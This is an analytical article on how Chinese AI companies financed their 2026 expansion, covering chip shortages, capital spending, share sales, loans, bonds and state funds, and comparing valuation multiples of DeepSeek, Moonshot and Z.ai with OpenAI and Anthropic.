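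Tencent executive James Mitchell told investors in November that these prepayments had peaked but would stay around that level through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects a marked improvement in 2028. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alibaba doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of 2028.

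### Chips or money

Chinese companies could be spending less than American ones because they can't get the chips or because they can't pay for them. Tencent's results for the third quarter of 2025 are the clearest evidence for the first explanation. It spent only 13 billion yuan on capex, 24% less than a year earlier, though it could have afforded several times as much, with free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan and net cash of 102.4 billion. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that chip supply was limiting Tencent's cloud business in mainland China.

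BOFIT attributes the shortage to export controls. The United States bars Nvidia, AMD and Intel from exporting their most advanced chips to China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict exports of the machines that Chinese manufacturers would need to make comparable ones. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capex on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs, though they are now shifting toward domestic ones.

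Chip supply improved in 2026. Tian and Wright cite greater output from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer; easier access to Nvidia's H200 chips, which began shipping in August; and the use of advanced chips in other countries. Tencent's third-quarter capex was more than six times that of a year earlier. Such a jump is hard to explain if money had been the main obstacle before.

Higher prices account for some of the increase. BOFIT reports that China's imports of integrated circuits rose 58% in value but only about 8% in volume in the first seven months of 2026. The average price therefore rose by roughly 46%. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and AI equipment prices may have changed by a different amount. If they rose as much, a 103% increase in spending would buy only 39% more equipment. Alibaba also named rising component prices as a reason for its higher capex, and Lau expects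 equipment to stay expensive in 2027.

Goujon and colleagues warned in August that new American restrictions could limit the renting of computing power from foreign clouds. On 16 November the United States tightened access again by requiring licences for some overseas data center deals that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Three days later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that cloud growth could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% the following year, and that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centers. Alibaba is waiting for its own Zhenwu V900 chip, which is due to enter mass production in early 2027, and Wu did not give demand as the reason for the weaker outlook.

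Tencent's Lau said the restrictions could delay the company's next model because training needs the advanced chips, while Chinese chips can handle inference for efficient models. If he is right, the shortage limits how fast Chinese companies can improve their models more than it limits sales of access to existing ones.

Wright told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run (quoted in *China's AI financing gap*, Stan, 2026). The third-quarter accounts give him some support, since Tencent went from net cash of 58 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 14 billion at the end of September. But net figures make the position look tighter than it is. Tencent held 511 billion yuan of cash in June before subtracting its borrowing, and Alibaba held 475 billion in cash and liquid investments. Moody's regards such reserves as a major strength.

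Chip supply therefore looks like a tighter limit than money for Alibaba and Tencent in 2026 and probably 2027. Money could become the tighter limit soon after supply improves. If Alibaba could buy enough chips to double its capex to about 100 billion yuan a quarter, and its operations kept bringing in 16 billion a quarter, its June reserves would cover the difference for less than a year and a half. The shortage also raises prices and probably forces buyers to pay early to secure deliveries, which uses up their money faster.

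Lack of money already limits the specialist developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company can't afford to train the largest models. Such a lab would gain little from an unlimited supply of H200s unless somebody else paid for them. The hyperscalers that rent computing power to the labs are also now spending more cash than they earn.

### Spending compared with model revenue

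The year's infrastructure spending is 13 times model revenue in China and nearly 8 times in the United States.

A data center bought in 2026 will earn money for years, so these percentages don't mean that China is losing 92 cents of every dollar it invests. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about $28 billion per year of use in China and $160 billion in the United States, or 2.6 and 1.5 times current revenue. These figures count only equipment bought in 2026, but they are closer than the full purchase price to the cost that a year's revenue has to cover.

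Companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and the chips already in use before they can spend revenue on more chips, and subtracting those costs makes the Chinese position look worse. If the seven Chinese companies have an average gross margin of 30%, they keep about $3.2 billion a year, and China's AI spending is 43 times that. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep about $58 billion at margins of 39% and 65%, and American spending is 14 times that. The 30% is a guess based on the few margins available, but even at 45%, China's AI spending would be 29 times what the seven companies keep.

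The revenue counts also leave out many of the companies that spend on infrastructure, and including more revenue lowers both countries' ratios of spending to revenue. Counting Alibaba's broader AI sales lowers the Chinese ratio to about 9. Adding the rest of the industry's revenue to the American side lowers that ratio to between 4 and 5, depending on how much of the revenue is American. China still spends about twice as much as the United States for each dollar of AI revenue, so the comparison between the countries is more reliable than either ratio.

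The investment bank Jefferies avoids part of this problem by comparing the big cloud companies' capex with their own cloud revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, capex was 176% of cloud revenue in China and 130% in the United States. Over the previous four quarters, it averaged 111% in China and 119% in the United States, so the Chinese companies had been slightly more cautious until their spending jumped. China's disadvantage is much smaller by this measure because cloud revenue includes storage, databases and rented machines as well as models.

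Jefferies thinks American cloud companies may be at greater risk because they have to recover their investment mainly from cloud customers, whereas Alibaba and Tencent can also use AI to sell more advertising and goods. Tian and Wright are less confident about those extra sales because they depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth is slowing.

The accounts support both views. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 19% in the third quarter, and the company gives better AI targeting as one reason. But Alibaba's income from merchants' advertising and fees fell 7% in the June quarter, though it rose 1% after adjusting for a change in how the company records incentives. Alibaba attributed the result to slower sales on its shopping sites.

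## Where the money for China's AI expansion comes from

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are spending more cash than their businesses bring in, and the specialist developers lose money, so they all need outside money to keep buying computing power. Tian and Wright find that Chinese companies raise it mainly by selling shares and borrowing from banks, while the big American companies sell bonds. Money raised from shares doesn't have to be repaid, unlike a loan, but a company may not find buyers for its shares when the market is falling.

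According to 凤凰网, Rhodium Group put equity investment in China's AI sector at 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) by 21 August 2026. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. The 2025 figure covers only private investment, while the 2026 figure also includes sales of shares to the public, but the two are comparable because none of the four companies was listed in 2025. The 179 billion yuan is almost seven times their combined annualized revenue.

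### Profits from other businesses

The simplest source of money is profit that a company keeps instead of paying out. If Tencent earns 10 billion yuan from games and spends it on servers, it owes no interest, though its shareholders give up a possible dividend.

Tian and Wright worry about where these profits come from. In 2025, 57% of the big cloud companies' revenue depended on Chinese consumers, through shopping, entertainment and advertising, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). The adjusted profit of Alibaba's e-commerce group fell 44% in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. A price war can end, so the fall in profit is weaker evidence of a lasting decline than slow growth in household spending.

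### Selling shares: Z.ai and Alibaba

A listed company can raise money quickly through a placement, in which it sells new shares directly to a few investors, usually below the market price. The disadvantage for existing shareholders is that they own a smaller part of the company afterwards.

Z.ai raised money in 2026 through an initial public offering, two placements and a convertible bond. Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* and Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026) cover the sale of new shares and convertible bonds that raised $5 billion.

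| Month in 2026 | Method | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong | HK$4.3 billion | $0.55 billion |
| July | Placement | HK$31.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| September | Placement | HK$15.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| September | Convertible bond | 20.14 billion yuan | $3.0 billion |

The total, about $9.6 billion, is six times the annualized revenue that Rhodium Group gives for the company.

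In the September placement, Z.ai sold 21.97 million shares at HK$714 each, 10% below the previous closing price of HK$793. Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) gives proceeds of HK$15.68 billion before fees and HK$15.66 billion after. The discount cost Z.ai much more than the fees, because the same shares would have raised another HK$1.7 billion ($220 million) at the previous closing price. A shareholder who owned 1% of Z.ai before the placement owned 0.955% afterwards, and would own about 0.91% if the buyers of the bond also converted it into shares.

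Z.ai would have needed to sell far fewer new shares in June. Its share price peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June, more than 25 times the HK$116.20 at which trading began in January, and had fallen 76% by 14 September. At the peak, with the same 10% discount, Z.ai could have raised the money by selling 5.8 million shares.

Z.ai was also spending quickly. It said in September that it had used all the IPO money and nearly 35% of the money from the July placement. It spent the July portion, about HK$11 billion ($1.4 billion), in at most two and a half months. At that pace, the money left from July and September would last less than 14 months. It could last longer, because some of the spending may have been on one-time equipment purchases and Z.ai's revenue was growing. But the company already plans to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai. Analysts said in June that Z.ai would need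 to keep raising money for about three years, according to Dina (2026) in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*.

Lee reports that Alibaba raised about $10.2 billion in August through a share placement to support its AI development. That is about 68 billion yuan, which is almost exactly equal to its capital expenditure in the June quarter and to most of its 79 billion yuan cash shortfall from April to September. Alibaba did not need the money immediately, since it had 475 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June. It may have wanted to sell shares while it could, because it doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of 2028.

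### Venture capital

Moonshot and DeepSeek are not listed, so they sell stakes privately to venture capital funds and companies such as Tencent. The buyers can't easily resell these stakes, and usually hope to sell them once the company goes public.

Chinese investors often require a way to get their money back. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause. The clause obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a deadline for its IPO. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable too.

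Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan in a startup, which must repay the money with 8% annual compound interest if it doesn't go public within five years. If the startup misses the deadline, it owes the fund about 147 million yuan. An investment on these terms is much like a loan, and repayment comes due when the business is already in trouble. A developer as sought after as DeepSeek can probably refuse such terms.

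The data company IT Juzi counts more private investment than Rhodium Group does, even though its total stops seven weeks earlier and excludes sales by listed companies. Chinese AI startups raised over 300 billion yuan ($45 billion) in the first half of 2026 by IT Juzi's count, more than in all of 2025, according to *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI，光这30家公司就融了超1700亿元* (吴, 2026). IT Juzi's total is likely higher because it includes every startup the company tags as AI, among them makers of robots and self-driving systems. About 30% of the money went to the model developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun.

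American startups still raise far more money than Chinese ones. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, cites venture investment across all industries of $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. For AI alone, Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stan. Chinese investment was therefore 7.5% of American investment across all industries and 4.3% in AI. The index probably undercounts investment in China, where state funds also invest in AI.

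Foreign money used to fill part of this gap. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. The United States has since restricted US investment in some Chinese AI companies.

### Bank loans and leases

A loan doesn't change who owns the company, but the borrower has to pay interest and the bank usually wants collateral. A cloud company can offer a data center, but most of a model developer's value is in the knowledge of a few hundred researchers, which a bank can't seize and sell.

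虎嗅网 reports that ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion (roughly 198 billion yuan) from about 30 banks in September, through a loan arranged outside mainland China. That is more than the four developers raised from investors in eight months.

Borrowing in yuan is cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five American hyperscalers paid an average of about 4.4% on long-term bonds. On 10 billion yuan, that difference is 160 million yuan a year. The gap probably has more to do with low interest rates in China than with lenders' particular trust in Tencent, and ByteDance may pay a good deal more on a dollar loan.

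Small AI companies can borrow much less. Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026) describes a new kind of loan from Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and other state lenders, which assess borrowers by their computing power and token use instead of their buildings. The loans are typically several million yuan. Sellers on the Chinese second-hand site Goofish were asking nearly $3 million, or about 20 million yuan, for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), a repost of Stan's article. At that price, a loan of 5 million yuan would cover a quarter of the cost of one server.

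Data center operators also use financing leases. A leasing company buys the chips, and the operator pays for them over several years. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing center projects in China involved such leases. An operator that already owns chips can sell them to a leasing company and rent them back to raise cash for more. One company in Sichuan did this and went bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies took losses in the second quarter. A leasing company can take its chips back, but nobody knows what they will be worth after three years.

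Chinese banks may also become more cautious. Yap points out that state banks have orders to favor technology companies, but rising bad loans elsewhere could reduce how much they lend overall.

### The bond market

In the first half of 2026, the five American hyperscalers borrowed $163 billion more than they repaid, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. They did this mainly by selling long-term bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can buy and trade. The $163 billion is more than Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in all of 2026.

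The BIS, an international organization of central banks, says the American hyperscalers sold over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, before subtracting repayments. It adds that they have also borrowed through arrangements that keep debt off their balance sheets, so net borrowing figures taken from their accounts may be too low.

Lenders have become less eager to fund these companies. Investors offered almost $5 for every dollar of bonds on sale in February but less than $2 in July, according to Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist. That month Amazon had to pay 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points more interest on the longest-term bonds in a $25 billion issue. The increase adds about $2 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed, which Amazon can easily afford.

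Rhodium Group's statement that Chinese AI firms "have not yet turned to bond financing" is wrong if taken literally. Its study includes an interest rate of about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds from Tencent and Baidu, and Z.ai completed its $3 billion bond issue the day after the study appeared. 虎嗅网's statement that Chinese companies hardly use bonds is more accurate. Z.ai's issue was less than 2% of what the five American companies borrowed in six months.

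Tian and Wright say companies prefer loans partly because they can disclose less. A company that sells bonds has to disclose its finances to the whole market, while a bank requires less public information and likes data centers as collateral.

Z.ai's bond pays no interest and sold for 100.5% of its face value, so buyers who hold it to maturity will get back slightly less than they paid. They accepted this because they can exchange the bond for shares at HK$892.50 each. If the share price rises to HK$1,000, a holder who converts makes about 12%. If it stays below HK$892.50, the holder can take the money back in September 2027.

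Z.ai can redeem the bonds early from February 2027 if its shares trade at least 30% above the conversion price for 20 out of 30 trading days. That would push holders to convert.

The bond is therefore cheap for Z.ai only if its shares do well. They closed at HK$721 on the first trading day after the announcement, and would have to rise 24% from there to make conversion worthwhile. If they don't, Z.ai will have to repay $3 billion, nearly twice its annualized revenue in August, at a time when new shares would be hard to sell.

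Chinese companies may soon need more debt of every kind. Caixin (2026) reports that Moody's thinks Chinese cloud companies rely more on debt than American ones because they have smaller revenues and weaker finances. Moody's was counting all debt, most of which may be bank loans, so its view doesn't necessarily contradict Rhodium Group's finding.

### State money

Chinese governments invest in technology mainly through guidance funds. A ministry or city puts money into a fund that is supposed to attract private investors to the same industry. Often a national fund finances regional funds, which finance the private venture capital funds that choose the companies. Wang puts the capital committed to guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, though governments hadn't paid in all of it and some was for infrastructure.

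Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions provide about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, they provide 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%. Private investors provide most of the investment in models and applications. 凤凰网 dates the 25% figure to 2026, while 虎嗅网 says the figures for chips and servers cover the period since 2023.

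The 25% figure probably understates the state's role. If a city supplies 80 million yuan of a private fund's 100 million and the fund invests in Moonshot, the whole investment would presumably count as private in a tally of direct investors. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

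PitchBook and ChinaTalk agree that foreign investors have retreated and that the state matters more, but they differ on how its money affects investment. PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private investment, says the market is becoming "more selective", with capital going to later-stage companies in fields that match national goals. Wang, in ChinaTalk, describes governments and private funds crowding into the same few fields, and says the state has prioritized early-stage companies over the past 18 months.

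Both could be right about the stage of the companies being funded. A few rounds as large as DeepSeek's can put most of the money into mature companies, even if most state fund investments, by number, are in young ones.

Wang adds that state funding brings more short-term pressure than it appears to. A national fund may have a horizon of 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want to show results before they leave. They often require a company to invest part of the money locally, so a developer might have to open an office it doesn't need.

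Tian and Wright expect even more aggressive state investment to go to chips rather than to the leading model developers. MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that semiconductors already get the heaviest state support, while models get less direct help. The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has raised about 687 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014, while a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan, which it has to spread across computing, data and applications.

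Private investors, unlike the state, favor model developers. Model developers raised 160 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to IT Juzi, while companies working on chips, computing and training software raised 73 billion. The state's preference for chips may still help developers indirectly, because more Chinese chips would ease the shortage that holds them back.

DeepSeek is the main evidence against Rhodium Group's expectation. Global Neighbours reported that potential investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round included state-backed funds, the national social security fund, Hangzhou state capital and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The round raised 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in June. In July, Chen listed DeepSeek and Z.ai among companies in which the state has invested.

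None of these accounts gives the state's share of DeepSeek's round. Even if the state had supplied all 51 billion yuan, that would be only 15% of the 344 billion in the Big Fund's latest round. State investment can also attract other investors. Among 4,115 Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture investors, 71% got the government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from Stanford's SCCEI. But those figures end in 2023, and DeepSeek hardly needed help finding investors.

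DeepSeek raised its next round, in October, from big companies. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, puts the round at $12 billion or more, backed by Tencent, and mentions reports of up to $15 billion. Stan also reports $15 billion, names the battery maker CATL as a second backer and puts DeepSeek's total funding at more than $20 billion. The higher figure fits that total better, since $7.6 billion and $12 billion add up to only $19.6 billion.

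The Chinese state invests in leading developers, but DeepSeek's case doesn't show that the state is ready to pay most of their costs. Tian and Wright wrote only that state investment would probably stay focused on chips, which still seems likely.

### How much depends on the stock market

Tian and Wright conclude that further expansion probably depends on the stock market because the other sources of money look limited. Model revenue is too small, consumer businesses are under pressure, developers have little collateral for loans, and the state prefers to fund chips. Private investors depend on the market too, since they buy into Moonshot or DeepSeek expecting to sell after a listing. DeepSeek's original backer, High-Flyer, also made its money trading Chinese shares.

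The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology exchange, fell 43% between late July and 20 November 2026, according to Stan. During that period, Z.ai raised $5 billion and DeepSeek completed its largest funding round. Z.ai's lower share price made it more expensive for the company to raise money, but both companies have been able to keep raising it so far.

Stock market listings would test Chinese AI developers' valuations harder than private funding rounds have. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO to raise about $3 billion, and that DeepSeek was preparing to hire its first chief financial officer for a possible listing on the Shanghai exchange. If public investors won't pay as much as private investors did, later private rounds will be harder to sell.

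The argument is much stronger for the developers than for the companies that build data centers. The 282 billion yuan of equity investment is only 30% of the 932 billion that Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, and developers use part of that investment for salaries and research. ByteDance contributes the most to the growth in infrastructure spending, and it has relied mainly on foreign loans. A crash would still affect the cloud companies, because developers use investors' money to rent computing power from them.

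American developers also depend on shareholders. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its IPO, according to Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. That is about three times what the four Chinese developers raised in eight months. The contrast between American borrowing through bonds and Chinese reliance on shares and loans applies mainly to the big technology companies.

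China's lower reliance on bonds could even be an advantage. *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) suggests that China's approach to financing AI may hold up better in a downturn than America's. Shareholders lose money if a company's shares collapse, but they can't force it into bankruptcy the way unpaid bondholders can. Redemption clauses and Z.ai's convertible bond weaken this protection, because both can turn investors into creditors just when a company is struggling.

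Wang argues that American restrictions on investment will achieve little because funding isn't the main constraint on Chinese AI companies. She thinks finding customers abroad matters more. Wright, however, expects financing to be decisive in the long run.

Wang's view seems more plausible for China as a whole, since 虎嗅网 reports that AI will make up only about 1.5 to 2% of the country's total investment even in 2027. The government could probably pay for much more if it wanted to. Wright's concern is more serious for a developer that needs billions of dollars for a model that may fail. Han Lin, China director at the consultancy Asia Group, told the New York Times that frontier technology needs risk capital that can absorb failure. Investors who can pursue a founder's personal assets after a missed IPO are not providing that kind of capital.

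## What investors pay for a dollar of revenue

Rhodium Group calculated a valuation of 163 times annualized revenue for DeepSeek and 21 times for Anthropic. At those multiples, selling a tenth of its shares would raise the equivalent of more than 16 years of revenue at the current rate for DeepSeek, and about two years for Anthropic. Chinese developers can therefore raise far more from investors than their revenue would suggest, as long as investors keep paying such prices.

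The table lists the five multiples that 凤凰网 published, each with the valuation and revenue that best reproduce it.

| Company | Valuation multiple | Valuation | Annualized revenue that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 163 | $74 billion, September | about $0.45 billion |
| Moonshot | 50 | $50 billion, August | $1.0 billion |
| Z.ai | 46 | about $74 billion, late August or early September | $1.6 billion, August |
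| OpenAI | 34 | $852 billion, March | $25 billion, spring |
| Anthropic | 21 | $965 billion, May | $47 billion, May |

The $74 billion figure for Z.ai comes from multiplying $1.6 billion by 46. It is close to the $71 billion market value that Huxiu (虎嗅网) gave on 2 September.

The list omits MiniMax, whose multiple was much lower. The same article put the company's market value at $15.6 billion, 20 times Rhodium Group's revenue figure of $0.8 billion. The multiple would be 26 with revenue of $600 million, which fits MiniMax's accounts better.

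Together, the four Chinese startups were valued at about $214 billion, or 12% of OpenAI and Anthropic's $1.8 trillion, but they earned 3.7% as much revenue.

High multiples aren't typical of Chinese technology companies. Moody's says Chinese cloud companies trade at lower multiples than American ones, according to Caixin. The newsletter China AI Dispatch describes a funding round that valued Evoken, a Chinese maker of AI video tools, at just over $2 billion, about 7 times its annualized revenue.

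### Older revenue or newer valuations

Rhodium Group's valuation multiples for OpenAI and Anthropic don't match the revenue in its headline comparison. Rhodium reports multiples of 34 and 21, but dividing the valuations in its table by the headline revenue of $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic gives 21 and 15. Tian and Wright must have used either older revenue or newer valuations.

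Older revenue is the more likely explanation, because $852 billion divided by $25 billion is 34.1 and $965 billion divided by $47 billion is 20.5. To reach these multiples with the September revenue, each company would have had to be worth about $1.36 trillion. That is possible for OpenAI, which had been proposing $1.4 trillion to investors before cutting this to $1.25 trillion in October, according to Ishtiaque's *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (2026). But Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a price near that. Its last private round valued it at $965 billion, and by October it was aiming for $2 trillion on the stock market, according to DoNews' *2026年最荒谬IPO”背后，藏着AI科技股的估值裂缝* (2026).

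If Tian and Wright did use spring revenue, their multiples are sound, because a March valuation should be divided by revenue from around the same time. The multiples of 21 and 15 are worse estimates because they divide spring valuations by revenue the companies hadn't yet earned. But applying the multiple of 34 to the $40 billion in revenue would be a mistake, because it would value OpenAI at 60% more than investors did in March.

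The Chinese valuations date from late summer, so American prices from the autumn are a fairer comparison. OpenAI's proposed $1.25 trillion is 31 times $40 billion. Anthropic's offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, or 19 times its annualized revenue at the end of October. Both multiples are slightly below Rhodium Group's, so the difference in dates doesn't explain why DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had higher ones.

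### How firm the 163 is

DeepSeek's revenue multiple drops from 163 to 74 if its revenue was $1 billion, as Epoch AI estimates. In early September, 虎嗅网 calculated a multiple just under 70 by assuming revenue slightly above $1 billion. If DeepSeek's revenue doubled between July and the end of September, as the reports suggest, 163 is about right for July and 74 for September.

The $74 billion was also a rumored valuation for a future funding round. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek's June round valued it at more than $50 billion and that it was seeking new funding at up to $71 billion. At $50 billion, the valuation at which investors actually bought in, the multiple on July's revenue is about 110.

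Moonshot's multiple depends just as much on which month's revenue is used. 虎嗅网 puts its annualized revenue in June at about $300 million, and a $50 billion valuation would be 167 times that. Rhodium Group's $1 billion figure therefore probably dates from July or August, around the release of Kimi K3.

### Stock market prices and private prices

China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR* warns that its table of multiples mixes stock market values for Z.ai and MiniMax with private valuations for the American companies. Rhodium Group's list has the same problem.

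In a private round, a few investors negotiate a price with the company. Anyone who thinks the price is too high stays out, so the valuation reflects the opinions of the most optimistic buyers. The valuation can also stay in use for months without anyone trading at that price, as OpenAI's March valuation did.

Private investors may also get rights that ordinary shareholders lack. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for 2% of a startup, with a contract that entitles it to get its money back first if another company buys the startup. At that price, the whole startup is worth $50 billion. If a buyer later pays $10 billion, the fund still gets $1 billion instead of $200 million. The price of the fund's shares includes the value of this protection, so it overstates what the other 98% is worth. The redemption clauses common in Chinese deals have a similar effect.

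A company's valuation after a funding round also includes the money it raised. Global Neighbours puts Anthropic's value before its May round at $900 billion, so about $65 billion of the $965 billion was presumably cash from the new investors. Without that cash, the valuation would be about 19 times revenue.

Stock market prices come from daily trading, but often in only a small part of a company's shares. Anthropic, for example, priced its IPO at $83 a share (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 18 November 2026). That valued the company at $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The company sold about 980 million shares, or roughly 5% of the fully diluted total (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Staff could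 also sell 10% of their own holdings on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026).

The next table shows the $1.5 trillion, scaled with the share price, divided by Anthropic's $81 billion of annualized revenue at the end of October.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Share price | Implied valuation | Valuation multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion | 19 |
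| First day's high, 19 November | $114.99 | $2.1 trillion | 26 |
| First day's close | just over $97 | $1.8 trillion | 22 |
| Low in late November | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | 16 |
| During trading on 2 December | $112.71 | $2.0 trillion | 25 |

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* quotes a comment that such volatility was unsurprising because opinions about Anthropic's future profits differ so widely. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, reports that the shares fell more than 10% on the second day and were below the offer price after four days. The November low comes from Scott (2026), *Anthropic (NASDAQ*, and the December price from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

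Anthropic's revenue can't have changed nearly as much as its share price in those two weeks, so a difference between multiples of 20 and 30 means little. But one between 20 and 163 is too large to dismiss as a short-term price swing.

Z.ai's multiple had already fallen well below 46 when Rhodium Group published that figure on 17 September. A multiple of 46 implies a share price of around HK$1,240, but the shares closed at HK$721 three days before publication. At that price the company was worth about $45 billion, or 28 times its August revenue. According to 虎嗅网's figures, it had lost over a third of its value since the start of the month.

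Z.ai's multiple had been far higher earlier in the year. According to Global Neighbours, Z.ai and MiniMax were both trading above 100 times revenue in May. At its peak on 26 June, Z.ai was worth about $170 billion, or roughly 250 times its revenue at the time, assuming revenue grew steadily between January and August.

### Faster growth

Growth is the simplest reason to pay more for Chinese revenue. If Z.ai's valuation stayed at $74 billion, its revenue would have to grow 2.2-fold to bring its multiple down to Anthropic's 21. At the 55% a month it averaged between January and August, that would take less than two months. Moonshot's revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold, and DeepSeek's almost eightfold from Rhodium Group's figure or 3.5-fold from Epoch AI's.

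The other companies offer some support for this explanation. MiniMax's revenue grew about fourfold between February and August, Anthropic's grew about 3.4-fold between early 2026 and the end of July, and their multiples were almost the same. OpenAI doesn't fit, because it was growing more slowly than Anthropic but had a higher multiple.

Growth is also worth less if each sale brings in little profit. Accounting for the company-wide margins in Rhodium Group's study makes the Chinese developers look much more expensive, and MiniMax no longer looks as cheap as Anthropic. Investors were paying about $32 for each dollar of Anthropic's annual gross profit and $87 for OpenAI's, compared with about $110 for MiniMax's, $177 for Z.ai's and over $360 for DeepSeek's. With Epoch AI's revenue figure, the amount for DeepSeek falls to about $165.

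### Income from today's users

虎嗅网's October article argues that investors are paying in advance for usage that doesn't yet earn developers any money, expecting some of it to turn into subscriptions, agent sales or hosting fees later. The article compares this to the years of losses that investors accepted at Amazon and Uber.

Hosting fees alone can't justify these valuations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are valued at a combined $198 billion. They would need to earn about $9.4 billion a year, three times what they earn now, for that to equal 21 times their revenue. A 30% fee on all hosted use of Chinese open models would bring in about $1.2 billion, and part of that would go to other developers.

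DeepSeek's valuation is easier to justify because so many people use its own software. DeepSeek Harness was handling about 92 trillion tokens a day in November. At 13 cents per million tokens, Menlo's estimate of the average price for open models, that usage would be worth $4.4 billion a year, and DeepSeek would be valued at 17 times revenue. But people presumably use the software so much because it is so cheap, and many would use it less or leave if DeepSeek charged several times as much.

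### Few shares to buy

Only two Chinese companies that mainly develop AI models, Z.ai and MiniMax, were publicly traded. Global Neighbours reported in May that a UBS analyst had pointed to this scarcity.

Scarcity may explain some of the spring prices, but it explains the later ones poorly. Z.ai and MiniMax were still the only choices in September, yet MiniMax's multiple had fallen from over 100 to 20. Z.ai's multiple was more than twice MiniMax's, though both stocks were equally scarce. Scarcity had eased a little by then, because Z.ai had sold more shares and Moonshot's plan to list may have persuaded some investors to wait.

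American AI shares may be scarce too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. He has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

### Expected help from the state

The news site Forkast argues that investors treat DeepSeek as "a piece of national infrastructure" and are betting that official support will matter more than ordinary measures of value. Forkast also says DeepSeek is profitable in a way many Western companies aren't, but it mistakes DeepSeek's high margin on API sales for a profit, when the company as a whole loses money.

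There is some evidence for the argument about government support. Fortune (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's first outside money came from the Chinese government. Graylin and colleagues describe the company as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, which would make its valuation hard to explain by its sales.

But state support doesn't necessarily make a company's shares valuable. A government that wants cheap AI for its factories and hospitals could help DeepSeek buy chips while pressing it to keep prices low. State support is a plausible reason DeepSeek's multiple is higher than Moonshot's, but Z.ai also has state investors and had a lower multiple than either.

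### Overpricing

Wang sees "bubble-like dynamics" in Chinese AI because money is arriving faster than the industry can use it. Private valuations rose quickly. Reports put DeepSeek's valuation at $10 billion in mid-April and $20 billion within three weeks. By September it was $74 billion. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August, and 虎嗅网 notes that the valuation grew clearly faster than revenue.

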